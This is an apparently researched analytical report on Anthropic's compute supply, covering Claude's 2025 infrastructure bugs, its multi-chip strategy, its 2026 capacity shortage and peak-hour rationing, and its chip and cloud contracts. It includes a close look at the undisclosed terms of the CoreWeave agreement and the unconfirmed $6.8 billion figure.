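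Small faults are also hard to detect statistically. Suppose a model normally answers 800 of 1,000 test questions correctly. Chance alone shifts that score by about a dozen. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests and ruins half of those answers would lose about three correct answers, too few to distinguish from chance. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the loss would be about 64 and easy to see, but only if the test questions passed through the same faulty router as customers' requests. Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems that customers use.

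Engineers had user complaints to work from, but Anthropic's privacy rules kept them from freely reading conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. This made the failures hard to find and reproduce. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but at first no one connected them with a routine change made that day. Many users suspected that Anthropic was quietly saving capacity. The company denied ever lowering quality because of demand or server load, and the causes it documented are consistent with that denial.

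### What the mix of chips had to do with it

Developers who discussed the report pointed to the difficulty of running one service on three hardware platforms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). That difficulty explains why the bugs were hard to diagnose better than it explains what caused them.

The misrouting had nothing to do with chips, because any company with separate groups of servers for short and long texts could send requests to the wrong group, even if every machine were the same. It affected by far the largest share of requests of any problem for which Anthropic published a figure.

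The other two faults were specific to TPUs. A company with only Nvidia GPUs would have avoided them, though Nvidia's software can have its own bugs. Neither fault required several kinds of chip, since a company with only TPUs could have had both, and all its customers would have been exposed. But a company that maintains three compilers and three sets of kernels has more places where such bugs can occur.

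Using three kinds of chip did more harm once the faults had started, because it made them harder to diagnose. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on each platform, so the complaints seemed to contradict one another and pointed to no single cause. Engineers had to find out which machines had produced a bad answer before they could compare it with the most recent change, a step they could have skipped with one kind of chip. Meanwhile, most users on the other machines reported no problem.

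The separation also limited the damage. Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Bedrock or Vertex AI, and few requests on those two services were misrouted.

### Cheaper porting

Moving a model to a new kind of chip used to be slow enough to rule out most suppliers. *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding* (Downing, 2026) reports that the software work for AMD's MI355X GPU would once have taken up to 12 months. It took about three days with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, which wrote almost all of the kernels. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, has described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware.

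The three-day figure covers only part of the porting work. Anthropic presented it to investors during its share sale, and it applied to one internal model and to prompt processing, according to 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026). In prompt processing, the model processes the user's text before generating a response. Both TPU faults of 2025 occurred during generation. The port reached a "usable" level of performance, which may be well below the chip's maximum.

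Still, cutting porting time from months to days changes which suppliers are worth considering. By July 2026 Anthropic was already using AMD's MI355X (James, 2026, *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*), which made AMD its fourth source of chips. Even with faster coding, Anthropic must check that answers are equally good on the new chip, and its checking failed in 2025. If AI makes porting less work, testing and tracing faults will take up a larger share of the work of adding each chip.

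SemiAnalysis thinks AMD is well placed for AI-written ports because its compiler and most of its kernels are open for anyone to read. Poor software was one reason Microsoft dropped AMD after one generation of GPUs in 2023, and unreliable memory was another. Microsoft skipped the next two generations before it came back.

### One pool of capacity

In its October 2026 prospectus, Anthropic described a "proprietary orchestration layer" that divides Claude's work among all four kinds of chip across the company's cloud suppliers. Anthropic told investors that the layer took "years of significant investment to build", as Forlini reported.

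Anthropic manages the capacity from all its partners as a single pool, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic招股书披露多芯片策略，分析师称或削弱英伟达定价权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Business Insider's reporting. Software moves jobs within the pool based on price, performance and other factors. Anthropic says this gives it more usable compute, makes it less dependent on any one supplier and lets it keep matching jobs to suitable hardware.

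The company hasn't publicly explained how the software assigns jobs. Any such system would need data on which models already run well on which chips, how much capacity is free at each site, how quickly each job has to finish and what each option costs. A user waiting for a reply needs a free server at once, while overnight document summaries can wait for the cheapest one.

Patrick Moorhead, who runs the analyst firm Moor Insights & Strategy, thinks the main effect is on negotiations, because a customer that can move work among four kinds of chip can push for a better price. Ashish Nadkarni of the research firm IDC adds that Anthropic is less exposed to shortages of Nvidia's chips. Brad Gastwirth of Circular Technology is more sceptical about any threat to Nvidia, because having alternatives doesn't cancel Nvidia's lead in performance, networking and software. Moorhead notes that Anthropic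 still spends billions of dollars on Nvidia computing.

Moorhead also thinks moving work between chips remains difficult, especially in training. This is plausible because the chips in a training run must stay synchronized. A mixed group would run at the speed of its slowest chips, and small differences in rounding could build up over weeks. Anthropic can avoid these problems by using one kind of chip for each run. Amazon built Project Rainier partly for training, and Google Cloud advertised a conference session, *Architecting for Frontier AI Labs*, on training the next generation of Claude on TPUs.

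### The cheapest suitable chip

Matching work to chips makes sense even if one chip is better overall. For example, two hypothetical chips might each cost $3 an hour. In an hour, chip A can do 100 document jobs or 50 coding jobs, and chip B can do 60 of either. A company needs to run 600 jobs of each type per day.

| Plan | Hours on A | Hours on B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on A | 18 | 0 | $54 |
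| Everything on B | 0 | 20 | $60 |
| Documents on A, coding on B | 6 | 10 | $48 |

Using both chips costs $6, or 11%, less than using the better one alone. The mix saves money overall if porting Claude to another chip and testing it there costs less than that saving over the life of the chip. The saving grows with the amount of work, but much of the porting cost is the same for a small company as for a large one. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson similarly says that smaller companies may not find the effort worthwhile.

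Minimum commitments weaken the argument. Suppose the company in the example has already promised to pay for 20 hours a day on chip B. Running everything on B then adds nothing to the bill, even though B is the worst chip in the table, while moving the documents to A would add $18. With commitments as long as Anthropic's, it should save more by choosing which chips to order next than by moving jobs between chips from day to day.

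There is indirect evidence that the chips suit different work. SemiAnalysis found that Anthropic was heavily involved in designing Trainium and wrote that Trainium2 was becoming something like a custom chip for the company. Anthropic probably put in that effort because it expected the chip to do some of its work unusually well. Meta also uses several kinds of chip. Its engineers' paper *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) says the company uses Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and its own MTIA chips to cut costs and avoid depending on one vendor. OpenAI plans to buy Google's AI chips as well, according to 东方财富网's *事关算力定价权！英伟达头号梦魇藏在Anthropic招股书中* (2026), though the terms are unknown.

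These cases make the claim plausible but don't show how much Anthropic saves. Calculating that would require the cost of running the same Claude job on each chip, which Anthropic has not published. Outsiders can test rented chips, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) does so for long coding tasks on Nvidia and AMD systems. But outsiders can't run Claude on those chips themselves, because Anthropic doesn't release the weights.

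### When a supplier fails

Using several suppliers fully protects a service from an outage at one of them only if the others have enough spare capacity. Suppose a company rents 25 units of capacity from each of four suppliers and its customers use 90 of the 100. If one supplier goes down, 75 units remain and the company has to turn away one request in six, rather than all of them as it would with a single supplier. To serve everyone through the outage, it would have to keep a quarter of its capacity free on normal days.

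Anthropic has had little spare computing capacity. In a November 2026 survey by the research firm Futurum, 62% of companies using Claude said that rate limits, capacity caps or plan allowances had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. The figure was 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Google's Gemini, according to Nick Patience. Some of these limits are commercial choices, because a company on a cheap plan will reach its allowance however many chips are idle. But the survey suggests that Anthropic would struggle to avoid turning customers away if it lost a large supplier.

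In an emergency, Anthropic could pause research and use its research machines to answer customers' requests, provided the right models already ran on them. Downing (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Patience asks how quickly Anthropic could shift its load to Google, Amazon and Microsoft if a smaller provider got into trouble. Anthropic hasn't published an answer, or figures for how much traffic it has moved during a supplier's outage.

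The faults of 2025 are the best-documented test of Claude's reliability, but no supplier was down during them. They show a weakness in automatic switching. A system that redirects traffic when a server stops responding would not have helped in August 2025, because the faulty servers kept responding with bad answers. The routing made the problem worse by sending users back to the same servers.

Some customers avoided the TPU faults by using Bedrock or Vertex AI. This supports a narrower version of the resilience argument, that a business with access to Claude through two clouds has a fallback when one version of the service has faults. The business has to set up the fallback itself and pay for any work needed to switch.

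Other failures come from Anthropic's own software, and extra suppliers give little protection against those, because a faulty update sent to every cloud will fail on all of them. After weeks of complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, Anthropic blamed "specific technical causes" and said it had released the fixes, according to Fortune (2026).

### More hosts for the weights

Every group of servers that runs Claude needs a copy of the weights. A single theft of that file would be enough for someone to run the model without paying Anthropic and without its controls on misuse. A second cloud adds more machines to guard, along with another company's staff, networks and security practices, which Anthropic controls less than its own.

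Clinton's 2024 description of a "frozen pristine copy" on every server addressed the worry that someone might have altered the model. It did not address theft, since a thief can copy a file without altering it. The prospectus warning that Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into Anthropic's business concerns its operations and computing needs, not theft of the model.

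## January to April 2026: demand outruns capacity

By 6 April 2026 Anthropic's run rate had passed $30 billion, more than three times its level at the end of December. Anthropic had ordered its capacity without knowing that sales would grow so fast. In March it began to ration Claude. In April it signed contracts with Google, Broadcom and Amazon for up to 10 gigawatts, most of it for later years.

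### How fast sales grew

AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* collects the run rates that Anthropic announced with its funding rounds. The table adds the April figures and the average monthly growth they imply.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Approximate growth per month since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About $1 billion | – |
| 2 September 2025 | Over $5 billion | 22% |
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | 16% |
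| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | 36% |
| 6 April 2026 | Over $30 billion | 54% |

If growth had stayed at the 16% a month of late 2025, the run rate in early April would have been between $14 billion and $15 billion, less than half the actual figure. A steady run rate of $30 billion would produce $7.5 billion a quarter, and *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) reports revenue of $11.6 billion from April to June, so the April figure was not a brief spike.

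Much of the new demand came from programmers. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Draws Google’s $40B Bet in Latest AI Megadeal* describes Claude Code as a breakout success with software engineers. Anthropic (2026) stressed its large customers, reporting that the number of businesses spending over $1 million a year at their current pace grew from more than 500 in February to more than 1,000 less than two months later. The 500 extra customers could be spending little more than $500 million a year between them, while the run rate rose by $16 billion. The rest of the increase came from customers who spent far more than $1 million, smaller businesses and individual subscribers, whose numbers Anthropic said were also rising sharply.

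### Rationing by the hour

Claude subscribers have one usage allowance for each five-hour session and another for the week. From 13 to 28 March 2026, Anthropic doubled the five-hour allowance at all times except 8 am to 2 pm Eastern time on weekdays, according to its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026). Customers on both sides of the Atlantic are at work during those six hours.

Before the offer ended, Anthropic tightened the limits for the same six hours. Free, Pro and Max users used up their five-hour allowance faster at peak times, though their weekly allowance stayed the same. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported on 27 March that users had complained for days before an Anthropic employee explained the change in a thread on X. About 7% of users would reach limits they would not have reached before. Subscribers to Pro, which is cheaper than Max, were the most affected. Only about 2% of those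 on Max 20x, which has a much larger allowance, would notice a difference.

Together, the two changes gave people a reason to move their work to quieter hours, though Anthropic presented the March offer as a promotion. The restricted window covers 30 of the 168 hours in a week. Anthropic could hardly have doubled allowances at other times if it had been short of chips around the clock, so its shortage was in the busiest hours.

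The restrictions fell on subscribers, whose extra usage earned Anthropic the least. They pay the same monthly fee however much of their allowance they use, while businesses that pay by usage bring in more money with every request. The API, which businesses use to connect their own software to Claude, also had rate limits. Anthropic raised those limits considerably for its Opus models in May.

Users also faced outages. In May 2026 Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* put the recent uptime of Anthropic's core services at about 99.1%. That equals almost 80 hours of downtime a year, compared with about five minutes at the industry's highest standard, 99.999%. The figure does not show how much of the downtime, if any, came from overloaded servers rather than other causes such as faulty software.

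Anthropic acknowledged on 20 April, when it announced its new contract with Amazon, that growth on this scale put "an inevitable strain on our infrastructure". Consumer growth in particular had affected reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours.

The shortage also depended on how Anthropic divided its compute. Downing found that most of it went to research and development. For example, a company that uses a third of its capacity for customers and two-thirds for research could give customers a fifth more by reassigning a tenth of its research capacity to them. Doing this would have left Anthropic with less compute for its next models, and it seems to have preferred to limit some subscribers for six hours a day.

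### Why Anthropic had not bought more

Amodei feared buying too much compute more than buying too little. In December 2025 he told Fortune that he would "rather have the largest revenue than the largest data center", because a data center is a cost.

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more compute if AGI (artificial general intelligence) was so close. Amodei expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years, which is what many in the field mean by AGI. He answered in part that revenue could take years to arrive even after a technical breakthrough, according to The Decoder. He gave the example of buying $1 trillion of compute that starts at the end of 2027. If revenue then came to $800 billion, he said, no hedge could keep Anthropic from bankruptcy.

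Amodei's own figures show how easily such a forecast could be wrong. He put Anthropic's revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025, growing roughly tenfold each year. The 2024 and 2025 figures match Anthropic's year-end run rates, so they are probably not full-year totals. The table starts from annualized revenue of $10 billion at the end of 2025 and compares several growth paths with a $1 trillion bill.

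| Growth | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | Share of the $1 trillion covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold in both years | $100 billion | $1 trillion | All |
| Tenfold, then fivefold | $100 billion | $500 billion | Half |
| Fivefold in both years | $50 billion | $250 billion | A quarter |
| None in 2026, then tenfold | $10 billion | $100 billion | A tenth |

Each of these paths would be extraordinary for a typical company, but all except the first end in financial ruin. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*, reported the same warning that if the growth forecast is off by just a year, "then you go bankrupt".

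The argument is convincing against a $1 trillion order but weaker against smaller ones, because a company with cash in hand can survive paying for some capacity it doesn't use. It also leaves out the harm from ordering too little, which by March had led to usage limits, outages and annoyed customers at Anthropic, some of whom may have left for good.

A company that follows Amodei's 10th percentile rule will usually run short of compute, so the shortage doesn't show that the rule failed. OpenAI took the opposite approach. In early April it sent shareholders a letter that presented its greater access to compute as an advantage over Anthropic and predicted that it would have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Axios' *Google's $40B Anthropic move is Big Tech's latest huge AI bet* (2026).

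### Google and Broadcom, 6 April

Less than two months after Amodei's warning, Anthropic signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027, nearly all of them in the United States. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, called it the company's "most significant compute commitment to date" and part of a "disciplined approach" to building capacity. The companies did not announce a price.

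According to Google Cloud (2026), Anthropic will get some of the TPU capacity through Google's cloud services and some as Google-built TPUs supplied through Broadcom. The arrangement relies on Broadcom's role in supplying TPUs, which Broadcom and Google secured with a separate long-term agreement to develop and supply future generations of the chip.

Broadcom told investors in its *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed the same day, that Anthropic would receive about 3.5 gigawatts of capacity through Broadcom. It added that Anthropic's use of this capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". This could mean that Anthropic may take less if its sales disappoint, or it could be a warning to Broadcom's shareholders that Anthropic might be unable to pay.

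Broadcom is also lending Anthropic money for its chips. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes a loan agreement that took effect on 31 March, six days before the announcement. An Anthropic subsidiary leases equipment from Broadcom for a quarterly fee. Broadcom will accept up to $42 billion of those fees in notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest a year, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it in cash. A $1 billion fee paid in notes would grow to about $1.43 billion after four years at the lower rate.

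The notes ease one of the problems Amodei described, because Anthropic can use the chips before it has earned the money to pay for them. They don't remove the risk of bankruptcy, since Anthropic still owes the full rent plus interest. The date suggests they belong to the April agreement, though the lease may also cover TPUs that Broadcom was already supplying for 2026.

### From 3.5 gigawatts to 5

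In May Anthropic said its agreement with Google and Broadcom was for 5 gigawatts. The simplest explanation is that 3.5 gigawatts come through Broadcom and the other 1.5 through Google's cloud. Consistent with this, Broadcom described the 3.5 gigawatts in its notice as only part of what Anthropic had committed to.

The deal with Broadcom may also have grown. On 24 April Google agreed to invest $10 billion in Anthropic at a valuation of $350 billion, with up to $30 billion more if Anthropic meets performance targets. Axios reported that this expanded the Broadcom deal. According to Bloomberg, as quoted in Business Today's *Google to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, may add $30 billion more*, Google Cloud would provide 5 gigawatts over five years and might add several more.

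In June, Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors that Broadcom's own April agreement gave Anthropic access to "another five gigawatts" from 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. His figure is higher than the earlier 3.5 gigawatts, perhaps because he was counting the capacity from both routes or because Broadcom's share had risen after 6 April. Either way, the two figures should not be added together, because Anthropic's May list has only one entry for Google and Broadcom.

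### Amazon, 20 April

Two weeks after the Google and Broadcom announcement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, in return for up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity. The contract covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations. It also covers Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Amazon expected Anthropic to use tens of millions of Graviton cores.

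Anthropic expected "meaningful compute" within three months, starting with new Trainium2 capacity between April and June. Trainium3 chips would follow, bringing the total to nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026. That is less than a fifth of the maximum, and the companies did not give dates for the rest. Some of the new capacity would serve customers in Asia and Europe.

Amazon invested another $5 billion at the same time and said it might invest up to $20 billion more. Even the full $25 billion would cover at most a quarter of Anthropic's minimum spending.

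In the announcement, Anthropic also came closer to citing extra supply as a reason for using a mix of chips. Two weeks earlier, it had cited better performance and resilience. Now it listed its "diversified hardware strategy" alongside new capacity as part of how it would keep up with its growing customer base.

### What could arrive in 2026

The table shows when Anthropic expected capacity from its main contracts of 2025 and April 2026, apart from CoreWeave's.

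| Expected | Supplier | Contract announced | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| During 2026 | Google (TPUs) | October 2025 | Well over 1 GW |
| From 2026 | Fluidstack | November 2025 | Part of a $50 billion programme |
| April to June 2026 | Amazon (Trainium2) | 20 April 2026 | Not disclosed |
| By the end of 2026 | Amazon (Trainium2 and Trainium3) | 20 April 2026 | Nearly 1 GW, including the row above |
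| From 2027 | Google and Broadcom (TPUs) | 6 April 2026 | 5 GW, by Anthropic's count in May |
| After 2026, dates not disclosed | Amazon (Trainium) | 20 April 2026 | Up to about 4 GW |
| Not disclosed | Microsoft (Nvidia GPUs) | November 2025 | $30 billion of capacity |

Anthropic expected to receive in 2026 less than one gigawatt of the roughly 10 in the two April contracts, so they could do little to relieve a shortage that was already annoying customers in March.

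The earlier orders helped more. In March Tan said Broadcom was "off to a very good start in 2026" in supplying Anthropic with a gigawatt of TPU capacity, according to Verdict. By June he put the year's total at more than a gigawatt. This is probably the capacity that Anthropic and Google had announced in October 2025. With Amazon's share, Anthropic could expect about 2 gigawatts of new capacity in 2026.

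22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, estimated from Anthropic's announcements that the company had about 2 gigawatts of capacity at the start of the year. If so, that capacity was on course to double by December, while Anthropic's revenue run rate had already more than tripled by early April. The comparison is rough, because revenue also depends on prices and on how efficiently the software uses each chip, but it suggests that Anthropic would remain short of compute for much of 2026 even if every supplier delivered on time.

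Suppliers often don't deliver contracted capacity on time. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguishes capacity under contract from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online", and notes that local opposition, grid connections and construction problems can all delay a site. On 30 June, Anthropic still had about $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

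To get more compute within months, Anthropic needed data centres that already existed or were nearly finished. Nvidia's chips had an advantage here, because Anthropic could ask any owner of a large GPU cluster for spare capacity.

The best evidence that Nvidia GPUs could ease the shortage quickly came in May, when Anthropic announced a contract with SpaceX for more than 300 megawatts of them within a month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for Claude Code on its paid plans and removed the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code on Pro and Max. It also credited its other recent compute deals for the changes, and some of Amazon's new Trainium2 chips were due that quarter, so Nvidia GPUs were not the only quick source of relief. Microsoft's Azure capacity, which also runs on Nvidia chips, may have helped too, but the companies did not publish its delivery dates.

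Nvidia's chips are therefore quicker to obtain only when someone has already installed them. CoreWeave announced its agreement with Anthropic four days after the Google and Broadcom deal. It had working GPU clusters and many sites still to build.

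## The CoreWeave agreement of 10 April 2026

Only a few sentences of CoreWeave's (2026) announcement concern what Anthropic will receive. The agreement is "multi-year", and the first capacity comes online "later this year". It begins with a "phased infrastructure roll-out", so Anthropic gets its capacity in instalments. CoreWeave also mentioned "the potential to expand over time", which is weaker than giving Anthropic the right to buy more on agreed terms.

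Anthropic will use CoreWeave's platform to run workloads "at production scale". In computing, production usually means the live systems that customers rely on. CoreWeave also wrote that the agreement would support the "development and deployment" of the Claude models.

The phrase "growing ecosystem of infrastructure partners" is CoreWeave's wording, from a release that quotes its chief executive, Michael Intrator, and nobody from Anthropic. Anthropic probably approved the text, since the dateline lists San Francisco as well as CoreWeave's home town in New Jersey. But a supplier's description of its customer's plans is weak evidence of why Anthropic wanted another supplier.

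The same day, Intrator called the agreement a "multibillion-dollar contract" in a television interview and said the capacity would include various Nvidia chip architectures at data centres in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026). The companies declined to give precise financial terms.

Anthropic and CoreWeave had probably signed the agreement at least ten days before 10 April. In CoreWeave's *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 7 May, Intrator told investors that the company had added Anthropic as a customer in the first quarter, which ended on 31 March. Anthropic therefore seems to have reached this agreement in the same weeks as its deal with Google and Broadcom, while it was rationing Claude at peak hours.

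### What the companies did not disclose

| Term | Disclosed | Not disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Price | "Multibillion-dollar" | The sum, and any minimum commitment |
| Length | Multi-year | The number of years, and how either side can end the contract |
| Size | Nothing | Megawatts and number of chips |
| Timing | In phases, from later in 2026 | The date and size of each phase |
| Chips | Several Nvidia architectures | Which ones, and how many of each |
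| Location | United States | The sites |
| Use | "Development and deployment" of Claude | The split between training and inference |

CoreWeave's first-quarter results help narrow down the price. The company signed more than $40 billion of new commitments in the quarter, including $21 billion from Meta, in an order announced on 9 April, and $6 billion from the trading firm Jane Street. If "more than $40 billion" means only slightly more, that leaves a little over $13 billion for Anthropic's contract, further orders from Meta and contracts with several new customers. Anthropic's contract was therefore probably worth between $2 billion, the least that "multibillion" can mean, and $13 billion.

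New CoreWeave contracts run for about five years on average, according to the same results, which gives a rough idea of the agreement's length. In its quarterly report, CoreWeave (2026) expected to earn all of its contracted revenue within 84 months of 31 March 2026. If Anthropic had signed by that date, its initial commitment ends by March 2033.

Perhaps only a small part of the capacity was due "later this year". In May, CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, said the company was still "largely sold out" for 2026, and Intrator said that the quarter's new commitments would mostly count towards its 2027 targets. Both were speaking about all customers together, so Anthropic may have got better terms than most, but nothing they said suggests that a large share of its capacity was due in 2026.

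At the time, CoreWeave was renting out three generations of Nvidia GPUs: Ampere, Hopper and Blackwell, from oldest to newest. In the first quarter it also signed its first contracts for the next generation, Vera Rubin. Several websites reported that Anthropic would get Vera Rubin chips. SiliconANGLE said only that this was possible, because Meta's new order included some of the first Vera Rubin chips. Anthropic may well get some, but "a variety" of architectures suggests that it will get other chips too.

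They will almost certainly all be Nvidia's. CoreWeave told its shareholders that it used only Nvidia GPUs because its customers' contracts required them.

### Inference only, or training as well?

Some coverage described the agreement as a contract for inference. According to Claw Times (2026), Amazon's Trainium handled most of Anthropic's training, Google and Broadcom would supply TPUs, and CoreWeave supplied Nvidia GPUs for "production inference". This account omits the $30 billion contract for Nvidia capacity that Anthropic had signed with Microsoft five months earlier, so Anthropic already had another source of Nvidia capacity.

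Parts of the announcement point towards inference. "Production scale" suggests live services, and CoreWeave wrote that Anthropic's infrastructure partners were helping more developers and businesses adopt its models. Intrator spoke of "real-world deployment" and of being at the centre of "where models are put to work".

The word "development" does not fit a reading that the capacity is for inference only, because it covers training and experiments. CoreWeave used the phrase "development and deployment" in April, and Intrator repeated it on the May call. SiliconANGLE took it to mean that Anthropic planned both training and inference on the platform, and Bloomberg reported that Anthropic would use the capacity to "build and deploy" Claude. "Production scale" doesn't rule out training either, because an AI company can use the term for any large, serious job.

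Neither company has said that the contract is limited to inference, and reading it that way requires ignoring the phrase "development and deployment." However, that could be a stock phrase that the companies chose because it commits them to nothing.

The hardware is only weak evidence of whether Anthropic will use the capacity for inference, training or research. Phased delivery of several GPU generations suits inference better than a large training run. However, CoreWeave could include one large cluster of a single generation, and smaller research experiments can run on almost any of these chips.

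Anthropic most likely used the first instalments of compute for inference, because it was short of capacity for customers in the spring. It can change the split between inference and experiments later, since the same GPUs can serve users during the day and run experiments at night.

### The figure of $6.8 billion

Many articles value the contract at $6.8 billion. The earliest appears to be MarketMinute's *The Great GPU Landgrab* (2026), an unsigned article dated 10 April, which a local newspaper's website carried as third-party content without vouching for its accuracy. MarketMinute named no source for the figure.

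Other details in the article make it hard to trust. CoreWeave had said that nine of the ten leading AI model providers used its platform. MarketMinute misreported this as CoreWeave itself being "the ninth out of the top ten AI labs" and attributed this ranking to Meta's order. It also wrote that the deal required clusters of 100,000 GPUs and that Anthropic aimed for 20% to 30% better inference performance, but neither claim was in the announcement.

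Later publications attributed the $6.8 billion figure to more reputable sources. Enterprise DNA's *CoreWeave Signs $6.8B Deal to Power Anthropic's Claude* (2026) repeated the price and the performance claim and credited CNBC. In July, the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors cited CoreWeave's press release and Forbes for the price in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The press release contains no price, and Forbes' *CoreWeave Announces Deal With Anthropic* (2026) reported that the companies had not disclosed the terms, as did Reuters' *CoreWeave strikes AI cloud deal with Anthropic, shares rise* (Sophia, 2026).

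Tech Jack Solutions' *CoreWeave Signs Reported $6.8B Deal With Anthropic* was more careful, noting that the price came from secondary reports and that the companies' own statements confirmed neither the price nor the Vera Rubin chips.

The $6.8 billion figure is therefore unconfirmed. It could still be right, because someone close to the deal may have leaked it. It also falls between $2 billion and $13 billion, but so would almost any plausible guess.

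### What $6.8 billion would buy

Anthropic signed compute deals worth $517 billion in 11 months, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. A CoreWeave contract would be 0.4% of that total at $2 billion, 1.3% at $6.8 billion and 2.5% at $13 billion. By this measure, CoreWeave is a small supplier to Anthropic whether or not the rumour is true.

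Comparing the CoreWeave agreement with Anthropic's long-term compute commitments understates how much the capacity might matter at first, because those commitments include spending well into the 2030s. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, a rate of almost $18 billion a year. Spread evenly over five years, $6.8 billion is about $1.4 billion a year, or nearly 8% of that annual rate. CoreWeave's real share will probably be lower, because Anthropic's bill was growing quickly and CoreWeave delivers in phases.

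CoreWeave's targets and first-quarter revenue allow a rough estimate of the power involved. It expected to end 2026 with more than 1.7 gigawatts in operation and annualized revenue of $18–19 billion, or about $11 billion a year per gigawatt. Its first-quarter revenue works out to about $8 billion a year for the gigawatt it had then. At those rates, $1.4 billion a year would pay for between 125 and 170 megawatts, roughly half of what Anthropic rented from SpaceX in May. That capacity would provide useful relief but add very little to the roughly 10 gigawatts in Anthropic's other April contracts.

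### No mention in the securities filings

Anthropic's prospectus or CoreWeave's reports to the US securities regulator, the SEC, might have shown the price. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared the amended prospectus of 10 November with everything Anthropic's partners had filed that year, and counted 18 relationships in which a company supplied Anthropic, invested in it or hosted its capacity.

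| Who names the relationship | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 4 | Amazon, Broadcom, Nscale, SpaceX |
| Only Anthropic | 8 | Nvidia |
| Only the partner | 4 | Akamai |
| Neither side | 2 | CoreWeave, and a data-centre landlord whose name Anthropic withheld |

Cape Fear found CoreWeave's agreement with Anthropic only in an investor presentation and in press releases that CoreWeave had "furnished" to the regulator. US companies can furnish a press release by attaching it to a report without filing the release itself. On 7 May, for example, CoreWeave (2026) submitted its quarterly results with a note that they "shall not be deemed 'filed'" under Section 18, the law that lets investors sue over misleading statements in filed documents.

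CoreWeave's quarterly report for January to March is consistent with this finding. CoreWeave identifies its largest customers only by letter in the notes on revenue, and lists only borrowing, share sales and a loan repayment as events since the end of March. In July, Cape Fear had also searched the full text of CoreWeave's 2026 filings without finding Anthropic's name.

Whether a supplier names Anthropic may be a clue to the size of the contract. Cape Fear reports that suppliers tend to name Anthropic when its yearly payments are large relative to their own revenue. All four companies for which those payments were at least 39% of revenue named it. Alphabet, at 4.1%, and Microsoft, at 2.1%, did not, but Amazon did at 1.5%. None of the seven companies fell between 4.1% and 39%.

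CoreWeave had revenue of $5.13 billion in 2025, according to The Next Web. Payments of $1.4 billion a year from Anthropic would be about 27% of that, which is inside the gap where the pattern gives no prediction. To reach 39%, Anthropic would have to pay about $2 billion a year, or $10 billion over five years. CoreWeave's silence is only slight evidence that the contract is smaller than that, because the pattern is based on seven companies, one of them an exception.

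Anthropic's omission of CoreWeave from its prospectus is even less informative, because it also omitted Akamai, to which it has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years. Anthropic may have included both contracts in a larger total without naming the suppliers.

Companies judge for themselves which contracts are important enough to disclose, though the SEC can question them. Cape Fear reported in July 2026 that the SEC's staff had asked SpaceX in May whether it had considered filing its own agreement with Anthropic. The same article treated the price of the CoreWeave deal as known, but by November Cape Fear wrote that its absence from both sides' filings "leave[s] the size of the tie open".

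### What Anthropic gained

Anthropic's main benefit from the agreement was more Nvidia capacity, some of it in 2026, which neither of its other April contracts offered. Claude already ran on Nvidia GPUs, so Anthropic did not have to port it.

CoreWeave could also install servers quickly, taking one to two months on average once it received a finished building with power, according to Agrawal. However, the buildings could be late. In late 2025, delays at an outside developer forced CoreWeave to move much of its planned spending into 2026, according to Alpha Spread.

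The quality of CoreWeave's service may also have influenced Anthropic's choice. CoreWeave noted in its release that it was the only company with the top rating in both editions of SemiAnalysis's ranking of AI clouds. This is better evidence than MarketMinute's claim of a 20% to 30% gain, because the rating comes from outside CoreWeave. But Anthropic has not said it chose CoreWeave for performance.

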